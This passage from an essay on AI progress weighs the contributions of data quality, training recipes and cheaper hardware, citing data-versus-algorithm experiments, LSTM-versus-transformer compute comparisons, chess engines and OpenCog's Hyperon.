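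The selection of text has mattered as well as its quantity. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection drew on a far larger part of the web and used a trained filter to pick useful pages. Better data cut the computation needed for a given test result by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of only about 15, well below the 44 expected from multiplying the two factors.

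Patel and Han warn that their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about one thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. Small networks have little capacity to spare for useless text, so careful data selection may help them more than it helps large ones. They also think better recipes mattered mainly because they kept very large runs from breaking down, an effect their experiment could not measure.

*Most algorithmic progress is data progress* presents Beren Millidge's argument that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name, because most of it comes from better data. Anson Ho finds this partly convincing. He notes that models had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. Ilya Sutskever expects this to continue. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2020 to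 2025 an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026.

### Did cheap computing lead people to the algorithms?

Legg and Moravec both argued that faster computers would help researchers find the right algorithms. If they were right, hardware also explains some of the algorithmic gains.

Gundlach and colleagues' results support this. In their experiments, an LSTM needed nearly 8×10¹⁵ operations to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁵. A $1,000 computer from 1998, running at 100 million operations per second, would have taken two and a half years to train that LSTM. The two graphics cards of 2012 could have done it in under an hour at full speed. A researcher who had thought of the transformer in 1998 would have struggled to show that it was better. Experiments still use a great deal of computing power. A March 2026 analysis of two Chinese companies, listed in Epoch AI's *Our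 latest work*, found that final training runs account for a minority of spending on research computing.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Carl Shulman argued more broadly that hardware had probably contributed more than the growth in researchers, because computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy replied that a constant number of researchers can still produce steadily better algorithms, and asked whether anyone could make a chatbot like ELIZA compete with GPT-3 by running it on a bigger computer. Her example shows that hardware alone was not enough, but not whether researchers could have found the better algorithms without the added computing power.

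Gwern, who in 2004 had dismissed the idea that algorithms would follow hardware, concluded in 2020 that they had. He also thinks that older networks would probably have worked in place of transformers, given enough computation. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, older networks would have needed about 350 times as much computation as transformers. At the recent growth in computation of 4.8 times a year, this would have delayed progress by less than four years, or by 22 years if only hardware prices had improved. The delay would probably have been longer, because older networks are also harder to spread across many chips. But as long as companies were willing to spend, the date of this progress did not depend very much on the invention of the transformer.

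Progress also depended on somebody deciding to try. Sutskever has said that the ideas already existed, but that the field lacked the data, the computing power and the conviction that combining them would work. Gwern thought that Google and DeepMind had the hardware, money and people to build GPT-3 but didn't believe in scaling as OpenAI did. Nobody could have predicted that belief from hardware trends, although cheaper computing made it less expensive to act on.

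### Designed systems with more computing power

Chess offers a rough guide to how designed programs respond to faster computers. Paul Christiano compared Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with a modern program that did not use neural networks. The modern program could have won the 1995 title with about a fiftieth of the computing power, while modern hardware would have let Fritz win at less than a thousandth of the cost. Hardware had therefore improved more than software for reaching the 1995 standard, but Fritz could not have reached the 2015 standard on any realistic computer. Mark Xu suggested a general explanation: each algorithm makes good use of extra computing power only up to a point, and new algorithms mainly raise that point.

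Integrative architectures may have a similar limit, but chess programs are too narrow to show where it would be. OpenCog's trouble with scale suggests a low limit for that version. Tests of Hyperon have shown that its memory can grow, but not that its reasoning improves as its memory grows.

Goertzel could defend Hyperon by citing Gundlach and colleagues, who point out that some algorithms might do worse than their rivals on small computers but better on large ones. Hyperon's modest results on a few servers therefore don't prove that it would fail on 100,000 chips. However, almost any unsuccessful design could be defended this way. To make the defence convincing, Goertzel's team would have to run Hyperon on a fixed set of tasks with ten times and then a hundred times as much computing power, and show that its results improve faster than a neural network's.
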